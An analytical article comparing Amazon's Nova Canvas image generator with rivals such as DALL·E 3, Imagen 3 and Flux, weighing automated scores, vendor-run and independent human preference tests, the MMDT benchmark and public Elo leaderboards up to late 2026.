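Amazon reported at launch that Canvas made better pictures than its competitors, leading them on two automated scores and in a human test. Google also tested Canvas, and its raters preferred OpenAI's DALL·E 3, a model from 2023, to Canvas.

### Two automated scores

The first score, TIFA (Text-to-Image Faithfulness), measures how well a picture matches its prompt. For a prompt such as "two red cups on a table", a language model writes questions with known answers, such as how many cups there are and what colour they are. A second model answers the questions from the generated picture, and the score is the share of its answers that match the known ones. Amazon used the benchmark's standard set of about 4,000 prompts.

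The second score, ImageReward, comes from a neural network that predicts which picture people would prefer. Its developers collected human rankings of pictures made from the same prompt and trained the network to give the preferred picture a higher number. In this kind of training, the difference between two pictures' numbers, $r_A$ and $r_B$, corresponds to a probability:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

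The scale has no fixed maximum, so a single score means little on its own. Amazon averaged the scores over 10,000 photo captions from MS-COCO. The table shows the results from *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*.

| Model | TIFA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Canvas | 0.897 | 1.250 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.891 | 1.082 |
| Flux Pro 1.0 | 0.875 | 1.075 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.863 | 1.052 |
| Flux Schnell | 0.882 | 0.999 |
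| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.881 | 0.952 |

On TIFA, Canvas beat Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large by only about six answers in a thousand, and Amazon gave no margin of error. Canvas's lead on ImageReward was larger than the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the five rivals. Even so, putting the average scores into the formula gives only about a 54% chance that a person would prefer Canvas's picture to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's.

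Google compared three metrics of this kind with human judgements in *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on its image model. Across 30 comparisons between two models, a question-answering metric similar to TIFA matched human judgements 73% of the time, the best metric 80%, and CLIP, an older and widely used metric, 43%. The better two rarely picked the wrong winner, but when the models were close, they often missed a difference that people saw or found one where people saw none. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a paper on a newer image generator, gives a similar reason for not relying on two other automated benchmarks, GenEval and DPG-Bench. A TIFA lead of 0.006 is therefore very weak evidence that Canvas followed prompts better.

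### Amazon's human test

Amazon also hired an outside company to run a test with trained raters, who saw one picture from Canvas and one from a rival, in random order and without the models' names. They chose the picture they preferred overall, a measure Amazon called "image quality", and the one that followed the prompt better. They could also declare a tie. The roughly 1,000 prompts came partly from public test sets and covered people, landscapes, interiors and artistic themes.

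| Question and rival | Canvas won | Tie | Canvas lost | Canvas's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, against DALL·E 3 | 54.5% | 6.4% | 39.1% | 58.2% ± 3.2 |
| Quality, against Imagen 3 | 48.2% | 5.3% | 46.5% | 50.9% ± 3.2 |
| Following the prompt, against DALL·E 3 | 39.4% | 22.5% | 38.1% | 50.8% ± 3.5 |
| Following the prompt, against Imagen 3 | 38.4% | 28.1% | 33.5% | 53.4% ± 3.6 |

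Amazon published the wins, ties and losses but no margins of error. The margins in the last column assume one result for each of 1,000 prompts. With $p$ for Canvas's share and $n$ for the number of prompts without a tie, the 95% margin is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Only the quality result against DALL·E 3 is a clear win. The prompt-following result against Imagen 3 is not quite one, because its range starts at 49.8%, just below half. The other two results are close to even. Amazon did not say how many people judged each pair of pictures. In its test of the video generator Nova Reel, it used the majority verdict of three raters. If it did the same here, there would still be one result per prompt, so the margins would not change.

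Amazon dropped any prompt that either model's filter blocked. This makes sense for comparing pictures, but it leaves out cases where a customer gets an error message instead of a picture. Amazon's figures suggest that Canvas blocked about 19 in 1,000 harmless prompts. If each of those counted as a loss, Canvas's lead over Imagen 3 on quality, about 17 prompts, would disappear. Imagen 3 presumably blocked some prompts too, so counting blocked prompts for both models could either shrink or widen Canvas's lead.

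The choice of rivals also helped Canvas. Amazon's raters compared it with only two models, and Amazon left Imagen 3, Midjourney v6.1, Ideogram v2, Recraft V3 and FLUX1.1 [pro], all strong competitors, out of its automated scoring. Midjourney would have been awkward to test because it had no API. Recraft V3 and FLUX1.1 [pro] came out only in October 2024, but Amazon included Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which came out the same month.

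### Google's opposite result

Google's own human test, updated in December 2024 to add Canvas, compared 11 models, including three of those missing rivals. The prompts came from GenAI-Bench, a public set of 1,600 written by professional designers. According to *Imagen 3*, Canvas came ninth on overall preference, ahead of only Imagen 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, and also ninth on visual quality and on following the prompt.

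In Google's test, Canvas won 41.4% of comparisons with DALL·E 3 on overall preference, 43.1% on following the prompt and 35.3% on visual quality. Google's standard procedure was to collect 2,500 ratings for each pair of models, which gives a margin of error of about two points, so these were clear losses. Amazon's test showed a clear win for Canvas over DALL·E 3, by almost the same amount.

Google, a competitor, ranked its own newest model, a second version of Imagen 3, first on all three questions. But it had no obvious reason to favour one rival over another, so its ranking of DALL·E 3 above Canvas is more credible than its ranking of Imagen first. Its prompt set was public, so others could repeat the test.

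The two companies' results for the other models agree. In Google's test, the first version of Imagen 3 beat DALL·E 3 in 57.3% of comparisons. Amazon did not compare those two directly, but its results for Canvas against each of them imply a rate of about 57%. The companies' results therefore differ mainly on Canvas. Amazon may have chosen prompts that suited its model, since it designed the set to resemble its customers' requests. The raters also differed: Amazon's had training and written guidelines, while Google drew a large and varied group from an outside platform. Canvas's quality setting could also matter, but neither company stated which one it used.

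### Accuracy in an outside benchmark

*MMDT*, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues that also tested the filters, measured how often the same eight image models drew what the prompt described. It used six types of prompt, with about 500 examples of each. Some prompts contained stray programming symbols or misleading context. Others described a scene and then changed it, for example by asking for a zebra and a giraffe, then replacing the zebra with a panda and removing the giraffe.

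| Type of prompt | Nova Canvas | DALL·E 3 | Flux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult ordinary captions | 31.4% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| Distracting symbols or context | 47.1% | 54.3% | 52.7% |
| Scene changed within the prompt | 14.4% | 33.5% | 20.3% |
| Usual and unusual combinations | 42.9% | 44.2% | 48.0% |
| Misleading context | 36.0% | 45.8% | 23.8% |
| Text in the picture | 34.0% | 21.2% | 60.4% |
| Average | 34.3% | 38.7% | 39.7% |

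The scores are low because the researchers deliberately chose prompts that other models had failed on. Canvas came third of the eight models. DALL·E 3 did better than Canvas on every type of prompt except those asking for text in the picture. On those, Canvas came second to Flux, even though AWS had told users not to expect coherent text.

Changed scenes account for most of Canvas's deficit against DALL·E 3. Without them, the gap in average score shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.5. OpenAI's service used a language model to rewrite prompts before passing them to DALL·E 3, which may have helped because a rewritten prompt could simply ask for a panda. A Canvas customer could have got the same benefit by describing the final scene directly.

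Canvas did best in a separate test with 2,848 prompts altered with typos or added strings of characters. It drew the right content 62.4% of the time, but Flux and DALL·E 3 were about a percentage point behind, within the margin of error. Canvas had the highest score of the eight models for attributes such as colour and the lowest for drawing the right object.

Amazon's raters found that Canvas followed prompts about as well as DALL·E 3, while Google's raters and *MMDT* both found that it followed them less well. Of these tests, only TIFA showed Canvas clearly ahead.

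### What public votes add

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a public vote on image generators. As *Image Generators in the Arena*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, describes it, a visitor sees a prompt and two pictures from randomly selected models and picks the picture that better reflects the prompt. Artificial Analysis turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. The gap between two ratings, $R_A$ and $R_B$, predicts how often model A wins:

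$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

In late September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* listed 165 models but not Canvas. It still included the second version of Titan Image Generator, which AWS had shut down in June, so retirement does not explain Canvas's absence. Titan's two versions scored 731 and 707, near the bottom.

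The table does include the two models from Amazon's human test. Imagen 3 scored 915 and DALL·E 3 scored 776, a gap of 139 points. Converted to the same scale, Amazon's quality results give a gap of only about 50 points.

Most of the difference probably comes from which version of Imagen 3 was tested. Artificial Analysis lists the second version, which Google Cloud's *Imagen 3* page dates to 29 January 2025, eight weeks after Canvas's launch, so Amazon almost certainly tested the first. In Google's test, the first version led DALL·E 3 by 56 points and the second by 118, a gap that roughly reconciles Amazon's result with the public vote.

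The rest of the gap could come from different prompts and voters, or from changes in the ratings over time. GPT Image 2, an OpenAI model, had a rating of 1339 in a June 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis table but 1171 in September. Only the differences between models' ratings are meaningful, and some of those changed too. GPT Image 2's lead over HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, for example, grew from 74 points to 151. The table's margin of error, usually about nine points for each model, therefore understates the uncertainty in the gaps.

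The public votes are also a check on Amazon's automated scores. The five rivals in Amazon's table form ten pairs. ImageReward scores put eight of the pairs in the same order as the votes, and TIFA scores six, while random guessing would match about five. Flux Schnell, a fast and cheap model, scored higher on TIFA than the more expensive Flux Pro, but voters put Schnell 87 points below Pro.

Canvas's position can only be estimated. If Amazon's quality result against DALL·E 3 held among public voters, Canvas would have a rating of about 834, close to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. If Google's ratings held, it would be 33 points below DALL·E 3, at about 743, and slightly above the second version of Titan.

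### How far the leading models had moved by late 2026

By September 2026, the disagreement over Canvas and DALL·E 3 mattered little to anyone choosing an image generator, because much higher-rated models were available. OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led with a rating of 1195. Even at the higher estimate of Canvas's rating, voters would be expected to prefer Sunburst's picture to Canvas's about 89% of the time. The second version of Imagen 3, the best model in Google's 2024 test, had fallen to 89th place, and DALL·E 3 to 146th.

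Canvas began to fall behind its rivals within months of its launch. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT Image 1, which scored 95 points above Imagen 3 in the September 2026 table. GPT Image 2, released a year later, scored another 161 points higher.

Professional raters saw a similar jump. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), they scored 18 models from 1 to 10 on qualities such as aesthetics and faithfulness to the prompt. GPT Image 2 averaged 9.10 and GPT Image 1 averaged 5.25. Imagen 4, the successor to the model Amazon had compared with Nova Canvas, averaged 4.61.

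Sunburst cost about $0.21 per image, roughly five times Canvas's basic launch price. But Meta's Muse Image, which was also rated higher than Canvas, at 1112, cost $0.01 per image, a quarter of what Amazon had charged for a Canvas image of the same size.
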